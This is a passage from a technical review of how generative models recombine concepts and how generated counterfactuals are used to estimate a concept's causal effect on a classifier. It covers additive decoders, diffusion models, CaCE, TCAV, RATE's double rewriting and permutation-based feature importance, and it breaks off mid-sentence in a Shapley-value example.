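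The most likely explanation is therefore a mix of gradual coverage and easier factors. Neither group tested this directly, either by giving shape and position a gradual correlation or by removing a whole block of sizes and angles.

### When a decoder is guaranteed to recombine concepts

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that one kind of decoder must generate unseen combinations correctly. An additive decoder divides the latent variables into groups, computes an image from each group and adds the images together. With two groups,

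$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2).$$

This forces $\gamma$ to be zero in the formula for a single pixel. The training data only need to include each value of $z_1$ and each value of $z_2$ somewhere, because the decoder can then add the two parts for any pair.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true process that generates the images must also be additive, with the same grouping.
- Each part must respond to its latent variables in a sufficiently non-linear way. If everything were linear, mixed latent variables would fit equally well.
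- The combinations in the training data must form one connected region, and different values within a group must produce different images.
- The model must reconstruct the training images exactly.

To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues used pictures of two balls that move up and down side by side. The 20,000 training images never showed both balls in the upper half. Additive and ordinary decoders both reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive one could generate images with both balls in the upper half. The researchers also scored how well the latent variables matched the true heights on the unseen combinations. Over ten runs each, the additive model averaged 89.5 out of 100 and the ordinary one averaged 73.7. The additive model's score was lower when the training combinations formed disconnected regions.

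Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that disentanglement alone is not enough, and that generating new combinations correctly also requires a restriction on the decoder.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a new combination makes sense. Suppose two balls can move along the same horizontal line, and the training data include positions (1, 2) and (2, 1). The decoder can also combine these positions into (1, 1), which puts both balls in the same place.

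### Occlusion and shadows

Additivity fails when one object hides another. Set B shows what goes wrong. With $\gamma = 0$, an additive decoder has to generate

$$\text{camel on grass} = \text{camel on sand} + \text{cow on grass} - \text{cow on sand}.$$

Suppose sand has a brightness of 0.8, grass 0.4, camels 0.6 and cows 0.3, and the animals stand in the same place but have different outlines.

| Part of the image | Camel on sand | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Additive result | Correct value |
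|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside both outlines | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Inside both outlines | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Camel's outline only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cow's outline only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The result is a camel with a hump that is much too dark, next to patches of sand in the shape of the missing cow. The decoder fits all three kinds of training scene exactly and still generates an artefact. (Set B doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem anyway, because yes-or-no concepts don't form a connected region.)

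Shadows cause a similar problem. A shadow that halves the ground's brightness lowers sand from 0.8 to 0.4. An additive decoder that learned this on sand would also subtract 0.4 from grass and make the shadow black, when the correct brightness is 0.2. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results still apply if a known transformation of the pixel values makes the image additive. Taking logarithms does this for the shadow's brightness, because halving then becomes subtracting the same amount everywhere. But it doesn't help with the shadow's shape, which depends jointly on the height of the sun and the height of the animal. No such transformation works for occlusion either, because at a pixel the camel's hump would cover, changing the ground changes the pixel when the animal is a cow but not when it is a camel.

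Many object-centric models, which represent each object with its own group of latent variables, handle occlusion by computing masks that assign pixels to objects. The masks let one object's variables affect how much of another is visible, so these decoders are not additive and the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still work better in practice. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that one such model, Slot Attention, succeeded in the missing-range conditions where the models in *Lost in Latent Space* had failed.

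### Learning from one changed concept at a time

*Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reconstructing an unseen combination from generating one. To test reconstruction, a researcher gives the network a picture of the combination and checks whether the network can reproduce it. Generation requires a way to specify the combination without such a picture. The mixed model that Träuble and colleagues studied could reconstruct a large object at a small angle, but had no single variable for changing the size.

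Markham and colleagues add a "context module" in front of an ordinary decoder. It converts random noise into a separate group of noise variables $\varepsilon$ for each concept, and then calculates the concepts as

$$c = A_0\, \varepsilon.$$

The matrix $A_0$ describes how the concepts vary together in ordinary data. Another layer turns $c$ into the input that the decoder expects. For images in which someone has intervened on one concept, the module sets to zero the weights that connect this concept to the other concepts' noise, and learns new weights for the concept's own noise. All the other weights stay the same. To generate a new combination, the module makes these changes for two concepts at once.

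In one experiment on the 3DIdent dataset, the ordinary images showed objects and backgrounds in colours from orange to green. A second collection had backgrounds from blue to red, and a third had objects from blue to red. The module then generated images in which both ranged from blue to red, a combination missing from training. The table gives the distance between the generated images and real examples of the missing combinations (lower is better). Quad is a set of simple computer-drawn images that the paper introduces.

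| Model | Quad, independent concepts | Quad, dependent concepts | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context module | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| Context module, all collections pooled | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary VAE, all collections pooled | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |

On quad, the module is clearly better, and the second row shows that its advantage depends on keeping the collections separate. On 3DIdent, it barely beats an ordinary VAE with no mechanism for combining the concepts. Versions that Markham and colleagues fine-tuned from an existing model scored 0.063, slightly worse than the ordinary VAE. The sample images show the intended colours, so the distance may be a poor measure of whether the right concepts appear together.

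The method also needs a collection of data for each altered concept, which ordinary photographs rarely provide. The paper proves that such data can identify how the concepts are represented and distributed. The proof doesn't guarantee that an unrestricted decoder will draw a new combination correctly, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Diffusion models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models rather than VAEs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction of change that would make the image more probable. The network also takes as input a label or text description of what to generate.

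Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied a common way to combine two concepts. If $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary images, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the distributions with each concept changed, the target is

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\, P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}, \qquad \text{with score} \qquad S(x) = S_1(x) + S_2(x) - S_0(x).$$

This is the same sum as for the camel on grass, with scores in place of pixel values. Using scores makes it more flexible, but the network has to estimate them for images that were rare in all three sources.

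They measured this problem with points on a plane instead of images. The points from $P_0$ formed a round cloud, and those from $P_1$ and $P_2$ were each stretched in a different direction. The target was stretched in both directions, so many of its points lay where the training data were sparse. The error was 0.11 with exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 examples. Adding scores isn't exactly right at intermediate noise levels, and a recent method corrects for this by generating many candidates together and reweighting them. With 256 candidates, the correction amplified the network's mistakes and raised the error for learned scores to 2.82, while the error for exact scores stayed at 0.11.

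Soiffer and colleagues then used images of rooms, with the target combination making up under 2% of each training distribution. The model sometimes generated couches and wall paintings together, but often generated only one of them. Couches and coffee tables, which compete for the same floor space, never appeared together in the samples shown, and the objects were badly warped. VAEs fail in the same ways, either dropping a requested concept or producing artefacts. The difference between paintings and tables fits the finding that concepts are easier to combine when they affect separate pixels.

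In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on computer-drawn scenes with ten values for each of two concepts. Every value appeared in training, but they left out more and more pairs of values entirely while keeping the dataset about the same size. The models became worse at generating the missing pairs as more were left out. Combining the colour of a sphere with the colour of a cube was easiest, followed by colour with the number of objects, and then colour with relative position. This order may be partly explained by the two colours belonging to separate objects, though counting was also difficult when no pairs were missing.

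These were small models trained on controlled data. A large image generator may have been trained on many more combinations, but Jeong and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which combinations a real training set contains. A correct image from such a model may therefore not be evidence that it can recombine concepts.

Changing the network's structure can help. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether models could draw more objects than any training image contained. Only some could, and in those models the scores were local, meaning that each part of the image depended on only a few pixels and a few of the requested conditions. Bradley then forced a failing model to use local scores, and it began to generate the larger numbers. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models because it changes the proposed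 cause directly. Like additivity, locality works by restricting how the parts of an image can depend on one another.

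## How well do generated counterfactuals measure a concept's effect on a classifier?

A generated counterfactual may differ from the original in more than the intended concept. Measuring how much this distorts the estimated effect requires knowing the true effect, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the process that produced the images or texts.

### The causal concept effect

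Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a yes-or-no concept $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big].$$

Suppose $f(I)$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to "horizontal" for a picture of a coloured bar. A CaCE of 0.58 for "red" means that making every bar red instead of green would raise this probability by 58 percentage points on average. The subscript $g$ denotes the process that generates the images, because the effect depends on that process. For example, pasting the same picture of a car into every photograph is a different intervention from having real cars drive into the street.

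For a concept with several values, such as hair colour, the definition compares two values at a time. It doesn't help with separate concepts that exclude each other, like a full beard and a clean-shaven face.

### Why correlation can look like an effect

The simplest alternative is to compare the classifier's average output on images that have the concept with its average on images that don't. Goyal and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. They could redraw each bar in the other colour, so they could calculate the true effect of colour, which was zero. The simple comparison gave 0.21 because colour and orientation were correlated in the dataset, as with the photographs of cows and camels.

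TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses a network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at an intermediate layer. TCAV finds a direction that separates the activations of images with the concept from those of random images. Its score for a class is the share of that class's images for which a small step in this direction raises the network's output for that class.

If most red bars are horizontal, the direction that separates red bars from random images may point partly towards "horizontal", so that a step along it raises the output for "horizontal" even if colour has no effect on the network's output. The TCAV score also depends on how many images show an increase, not on the size of the increase, so a tiny increase in every image gives a score of 1. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the true effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score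 was the maximum.

### Two estimates from a VAE

Researchers can rarely redraw a photograph with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives labels for the class and the concept along with the latent variables $z$. They used it in two ways:

- The decoder-only estimate draws a random $z$, decodes it twice with the same class label, once with the concept on and once with it off, and subtracts the classifier's outputs. It then averages over many draws of $z$.
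- The encode-and-flip estimate starts from a real image. It encodes the image, flips the concept label, decodes the result and compares the classifier's output on this new image with its output on the original. This makes it possible to study a particular image or group of images, such as those that the classifier gets wrong.

They tested both on four datasets: the bars, handwritten digits in different colours, photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into some of them, and celebrity faces. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse, and classifiers learned to ignore the object when the rooms were easy to tell apart. The table gives some of the results. The percentages are the shares of each class that had the concept, and the reference for faces is another estimate rather than a true effect.

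| Concept | Share in each class | Reference | Decoder only | Encode and flip | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
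| Pasted object | 99%, 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |
| Blond hair | 60%, 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blond hair | 99%, 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

On bars and pasted objects, the decoder-only estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect, while the plain comparison was too high in every case. Results on the coloured digits were similar. With the strongest link between digit and colour, the true effect was 0.094, the two VAE estimates were 0.097 and 0.099, and the plain comparison gave 0.154.

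The encode-and-flip estimate was much less reliable. For bars at 99% and 50%, it was close to zero, although the true effect was 0.39. One likely problem is that it compares a real image with a generated one, so any change caused by decoding, such as blurring, counts as part of the concept's effect. Suppose decoding alone raises the classifier's output by $b$. The estimate is then too low by $b$ for red bars and too high by $b$ for green ones. These errors cancel if the two colours are equally common, as they are at 99% and 1%, but the estimate there was still only half the true effect, so there must be another problem too. The latent variables may have kept some information about the original colour, so that changing the label would only partly change the image.

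These tests were also fairly easy for the generator. It had labels for both the class and the concept, the objects were always the same size and in the same place, and every combination occurred in training, though some made up only 1% of a class. A decoder may fail on combinations absent from its training data.

### When the reference is also a generator

For the faces, the true effect can't be measured, because nobody can photograph the same celebrity with a different natural hair colour. Goyal and colleagues instead used StarGAN, another network that edits faces, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, the encode-and-flip estimate was 0.513, close to StarGAN's 0.523.

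The agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one generator, but it can't rule out errors that both generators share. The researchers got the reference value by editing each test image with StarGAN and comparing the classifier's output on the edited image with its output on the original. This is the same comparison that gave about half the true effect for bars and pasted objects at 99% and 1%. If comparing a real face with a generated one biases the result, it could bias both numbers. StarGAN also learned from labelled photographs. If blond hair goes with make-up in such photographs, both generators could add make-up when they lighten a face's hair, and a classifier that distinguishes men from women would respond to the make-up.

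### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown, and tried them on the coloured digits.

The first check treats the class itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on a digit classifier, so a small estimate would mean that the generator is too weak. The researchers averaged the change in probability over all ten classes and measured an effect of 0.152. The maximum is $2/10 = 0.2$, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1.

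The second check uses a dummy concept, a label assigned to images at random. Its effect should therefore be zero, and the estimate was 0.003.

Failing either check is strong evidence against an estimate, but Goyal and colleagues stress that passing both doesn't show the estimate is right. Neither check involves two correlated concepts. The dummy label is independent of everything else in the image, so the generator has no reason to change anything along with it. A generator that added make-up whenever it made hair blond could pass both checks. Goyal and colleagues expect some errors of this kind, and give the example of a VAE that draws cars when asked for bicycles. They think their method reduces confounding but probably doesn't remove it.

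### More realistic and more varied edits

Later methods mostly search for changes that alter the classifier's decision, rather than measure the effect of a chosen concept. The researcher then has to recognise which concepts changed.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiVE, which uses the β-TCVAE described earlier. DiVE searches for several small changes to an image's latent variables that each flip the classifier's decision. It penalises changes that involve many latent variables or resemble one another. One version doesn't change the most influential latent variables, because these usually represent the attribute the classifier is meant to detect, and learning that a smile classifier responds to smiles isn't very informative.

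DiVE's pictures of faces were more realistic than those of Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method based on a generative adversarial network. On a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, DiVE scored 29.4 for smiling and the earlier method 35.8. But DiVE isolated the concept less well in explanations of a classifier for "young", where it changed 4.8 attributes on average, compared with 3.7 for the earlier method. Rodríguez and colleagues also put a β-TCVAE into another VAE-based method to see whether disentanglement would help, but the number of changed attributes fell only from 6.9 to 6.7.

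They also tested DiVE on a smile classifier trained on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't. Counterfactuals for such a classifier should often change the person's apparent sex. DiVE's did so 22% of the time when the target was "smiling" and 36% when it was "not smiling", compared with reference values of 75% and 67% for the classifier's bias. DiVE therefore detected the bias but greatly understated it.

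Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, tried to separate the changes. Their GAN has several "knobs", each meant to alter the classifier's output in a different way. Another network predicts which knob was used from the images before and after an edit, and training penalises the generator when the prediction is wrong. They tested this on a smile classifier trained on biased data, in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. One knob mainly turned hair blond and the other added a fringe. A separately trained classifier identified the knob behind each edit with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for a version of Progressive Exaggeration with several knobs.

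However, two knobs can be easy to tell apart even if each changes more than one concept. If one knob made hair blond and added make-up while the other added a fringe and made the face younger, the score could still be perfect.

Diffusion models have since made the images more realistic, but edits still cause unwanted changes. In chest X-rays, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that standard diffusion edits meant to change only a medical finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. Guidance, a technique that strengthens the requested change, had amplified these attributes too. Using separate guidance for the attributes that should change and those that should not reduced the shifts.

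Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, explain why many fast editing methods have this problem. They move an image in the single direction that changes the classifier's output most directly. For a classifier of blond hair, this direction can combine hair colour, make-up and sex. The paper's method, DiDAE, instead splits the internal representation of a large pretrained network into many directions and changes one at a time, within the range of values found in the data. A diffusion model then generates the edited image. When DiDAE ranks directions by their effect on a classifier, it counts only edits that flip the decision and measurably change the intended component. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, this ranking showed that the classifier relied on railway tracks.

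When a counterfactual changes one concept, changes to other concepts are sometimes intended. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a face old also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because the method assumes that age causes both and aims to measure age's total effect.

### Testing with classifiers whose targets are known

If researchers train a classifier to detect one concept, they know what a good explanation of it should show. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained a classifier for each of five features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. They also trained a diffusion model with a separate control for each of seven such features, including these five. They then changed one control from 0 to 1 while holding the others fixed, and recorded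 how the classifiers' outputs changed. They used labels from one network to train the diffusion model, and a second network to check which features appeared in the generated images.

The knobs also substantially changed features other than their targets. The pigmentation knob raised the second network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading for a bluish-white veil by 7.2. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat each result as the classifier's response to everything a knob changes, rather than to a single feature.

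Their first attempt at a known target also failed. They trained a veil detector on images from the top and bottom quarters of the veil scores. Almost no image had a clear veil, so the two groups barely differed in it (by 0.33 standard deviations). They differed much more in blood vessels (1.22) and in the network of pigment lines (1.12). The resulting "veil" classifier responded strongly to the knobs for blood vessels and pigmentation but only weakly to the veil knob, so it failed the test the researchers had set in advance. TCAV passed on the same classifier because its example images of veils came from the same labels and had the same confounding.

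They then paired images that differed strongly in one feature but were similar in the other six. Four features had knobs reliable enough to test, and the researchers trained four classifiers for each. Using the generated images, they identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 using TCAV. When they repeated the test with labels from the second network, they identified the right feature from the generated images for all 12 classifiers that had enough data to train.

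This is good evidence that an imperfect generator can still be used to identify a classifier's main target. It is weaker evidence about correlated concepts, because the matching had removed most of the correlation. A simple regression of the classifier's output on the features in ordinary images also got all 16 right. Rahman and colleagues point out that the main weakness of such a method appears only when concepts are correlated, so matched data can't expose it.

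They also tested 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Some of these responded significantly to the knobs even though they had no real target, so a significant response from any other classifier must be compared with theirs. The pigmentation knob raised the melanoma score in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on the main dataset. The average increase was about four times the response of the shuffled-label classifiers, after adjusting for the spread of each classifier's outputs. But the knob also strongly affects veils, so pigmentation may not be the only reason for the increase.

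### Counterfactuals written by language models

A researcher can ask a language model to make a film review positive and change nothing else. The result is usually fluent, but the model often changes other things. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o corrected typing errors almost every time, whatever attribute it was told to change. It also altered the length, tone or formatting of some texts.

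It's hard to say how often such changes matter. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had language models rewrite claims in different styles without changing their meaning. Human annotators judged that 81.8% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones, with an agreement score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

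In some sentences, it is difficult to change just one concept. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example "Person 1 is a gay man", in which one phrase states both a sexual orientation and a gender. Deleting the phrase to hide the orientation would also hide the gender. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats ideal counterfactual texts as unattainable and approximates them with rewrites by language models.

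### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to cancel the errors. They study reward models, which score a language model's replies and are used to train it. Let $R(y)$ be the score of a text $y$, let $W$ be 1 if the text has some attribute and 0 if not, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of the text that sets $W$ to $w$. For a text that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect is

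$$R(y) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big).$$

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, in which the language model has put the attribute back:

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big).$$

In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. The researchers added typing errors only to the reviews that did. For one of these reviews, the scores were:

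| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero, because neither has typing errors. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typing errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The decoder-only estimate for images has the same advantage over encode-and-flip, because it compares two generated images rather than a generated image with a real one.

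Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Let $Z$ stand for the properties that rewriting never changes and $\xi$ for those it might change, such as spelling.

1. The new value of $\xi$ after a rewrite comes from the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it.
2. The score is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z} + R_\xi$, so the value of correct spelling doesn't depend on whether the text has the attribute.

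The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(1, Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) = R_{W,Z}(1, Z) - R_{W,Z}(0, Z),$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone.

The first assumption is least plausible for entangled concepts. Suppose a language model associates positive reviews with exclamation marks. It may add them when it makes a review positive and remove them when it makes one negative. The two rewrites then differ in both sentiment and exclamation marks, and RATE attributes the combined effect to sentiment. Rewriting twice cancels changes the model makes to every text, such as correcting spelling, but not changes it makes in only one direction. The vowel experiment doesn't test this, because GPT-4o is unlikely to link spelling with the first letter of a review.

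The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original attribute. One reply in their data called a fish soup "one great example" of its kind, although it was labeled "not positive". GPT-4o first changed this to "wonderful" and then, when told to reverse the sentiment, to "disappointing". The original and its two rewrites scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.002 and RATE's is 0.052, but RATE's estimate comes from comparing praise with a complaint that was not in the original. Reber and colleagues saw the same problem with neutral questions, and recommend using RATE only for attributes that clearly apply to the texts.

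On widely used reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short replies did. This suggests that part of the apparent preference for long replies came from other differences between the texts. However, there was no known true effect to check RATE's estimates against, and the first assumption is hard to meet for length because lengthening a text adds content and shortening it removes some.

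### Texts from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a text benchmark in which explicit rules determine the correct counterfactual. It uses a structural causal model for each of three tasks: screening job applications, detecting diseases from patients' descriptions, and predicting violence against nurses. In the first, an applicant's gender affects the hiring label only through other variables such as education and work experience. GPT-4o turned each set of the variables' values into a text of about 300 words, following a given outline and author profile.

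To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and profile. They turned off the randomness in GPT-4o's output so that any difference between the two texts came from the changed values. The true effect of a concept on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts. The researchers compared this true effect with the effects that various explanation methods estimated.

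| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering of effects (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a fine-tuned network | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The second column measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so the language model's counterfactuals were no better than guessing on this measure. Matching searches existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. This avoids rewriting errors, but it can't help with combinations of concepts that are missing from the data.

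An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, gave the opposite ranking, with counterfactuals written by language models doing better than matching. It used short restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a text, which CEBaB rewards. In LIBERTy, a method also has to reproduce how a change in one concept affects the others. A model that rewrites an application for a different gender has to guess how much the applicant's education and experience should change, because the text alone doesn't determine this.

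LIBERTy's answers are exact only for its synthetic data. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, so if it used a warmer tone for women, the tone would count as part of the true effect of gender. Matching also benefits from a pool of texts produced by the same process, which a researcher with real job applications wouldn't have.

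## Should an edited input be kept inside the data distribution?

Suppose a researcher has a network trained on set B, which contains no camels on grass, and perfectly edits a picture to show a camel on grass. The network will produce an output, but researchers disagree about whether the output explains anything. Some argue that training never determined how the network responds to such inputs, so its response is partly an accident. Others argue that a trained network is a fixed function, so its response to any input is a fact about it. Researchers can also avoid such inputs by letting a concept's causes change along with it.

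Much of this debate concerns feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features, such as the words in a review or the entries in a loan application. The same arguments apply to any method that changes one concept, including the causal concept effect.

### What training leaves undetermined

To explain a text classifier's output, researchers often replace a word with a marker that stands for a missing word and measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example of what can go wrong, in which the language model BERT is trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. Each input is one word, so every explanation compares the output for that word with the output for the marker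 alone. The dictionary doesn't contain the marker, so its labels don't determine the output for the marker.

Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive and gives the marker 0.50. The importance of "superb" is then 0.48. Another classifier, trained on the same dictionary from different random starting weights, might give every word in the dictionary the same probability as the first but give the marker 0.90. The importance of "superb" would then be only 0.08.

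A simpler objection to deleting words is that the classifier's performance might fall because of "distribution shift", meaning that the altered input is unlike the training data, rather than because the words carried information. Hase and colleagues reject this argument for a single trained model. The researcher changed only the words, so that change caused the fall. A model trained on such inputs might have behaved differently, but it would be a different model.

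Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on off-distribution inputs are "socially misaligned", meaning that people misunderstand them. People expect an explanation to show how a model learned to use a feature as evidence. If the altered input is off-distribution, the explanation also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings, and no data limits their influence.

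Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but on a dataset of sentence pairs it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words.

On a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. Removing these words lowered confidence by 56 points in standard models but by 32 in models retrained on inputs with missing words. Some of the words' apparent importance may therefore have come from the standard models' unfamiliarity with such inputs. But the retrained models had learned to make predictions from just a few words, which could also have made their drop smaller.

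This remedy has a drawback when concepts are entangled, because it can change the rule that the network uses. Applied to set B, it would add pictures of camels on grass with the label "camel". If the original network output "camel" only when it detected both a camel's shape and sand, training on the new pictures would remove that rule. The researcher could then explain the new network but would no longer find the original network's rule.

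### Extrapolation

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when a researcher shuffles one feature's values across examples. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that the measure can be highly misleading when features are correlated, because shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. For example, if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

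They demonstrated the problem with a feature $x_1$ that determined the outcome, apart from a little noise, and a feature $x_2$ that had no effect but was correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ within the region covered by the data, but they also depended on $x_2$ outside it.

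A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. Few or no examples combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, so the box that covers this combination must also cover examples elsewhere. The prediction is about right if both features are high in those examples, but much too low if both are low. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many examples into such boxes, which makes $x_2$ look important.

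Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions varied much more outside the region covered by the data than within it. This supports Hase and colleagues' concern that chance details of training affect outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and two features had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly because the true relationship was linear, even in the regions without data. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

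Hooker and Mentch compared the permutation importance rankings with the true relationship in the data, and the rankings were wrong by that standard. But the forests' predictions did depend on $x_2$ when the combination of feature values was unusual, and permutation importance correctly detected that dependence.

The alternatives they recommend change what importance means. One is to draw a feature's new value from the values that are normal given the other features. By their formulas, in a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is $\rho$, each input's importance is then $1 - \rho^2$ times its permutation importance. That is 36% for a correlation of 0.8 and 2% for 0.99, so a feature the model relies on heavily can seem almost irrelevant. Another is to retrain the model without the feature, which has a similar effect because the correlated feature can partly replace it. These methods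 also need an additional model, either of the outcome or of how the features vary together. The later version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), summarizes this in its subtitle as "there is no free variable importance".

### A classifier that uses one of two correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend forced changes by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers that a program receives. Pregnancy depends on sex in the world, but in the program they are two separate numbers, and anyone can change one without the other. Because these numbers cause the output, a researcher can measure their effects without knowing how the real features influence each other.

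Their argument concerns Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution. To calculate them, one reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. With two features, the Shapley value of feature 2 is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. There are two main ways to define it:

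$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The conditional version averages over examples that have the known values, while the interventional version forces those values onto every example, even if the combination is unrealistic.

Let $x_1$ be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let $x_2$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The classifier outputs $f = x_1$, so the background doesn't affect the output. In set A, half the animals are cows, and 90% of the photographs with grass show a cow. The output for a cow on grass is 1 and the average output over the set is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between shape and grass.

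With the conditional version, knowing only that the background is grass raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Knowing the shape raises it to 1, and grass then adds nothing. The Shapley value of grass is therefore

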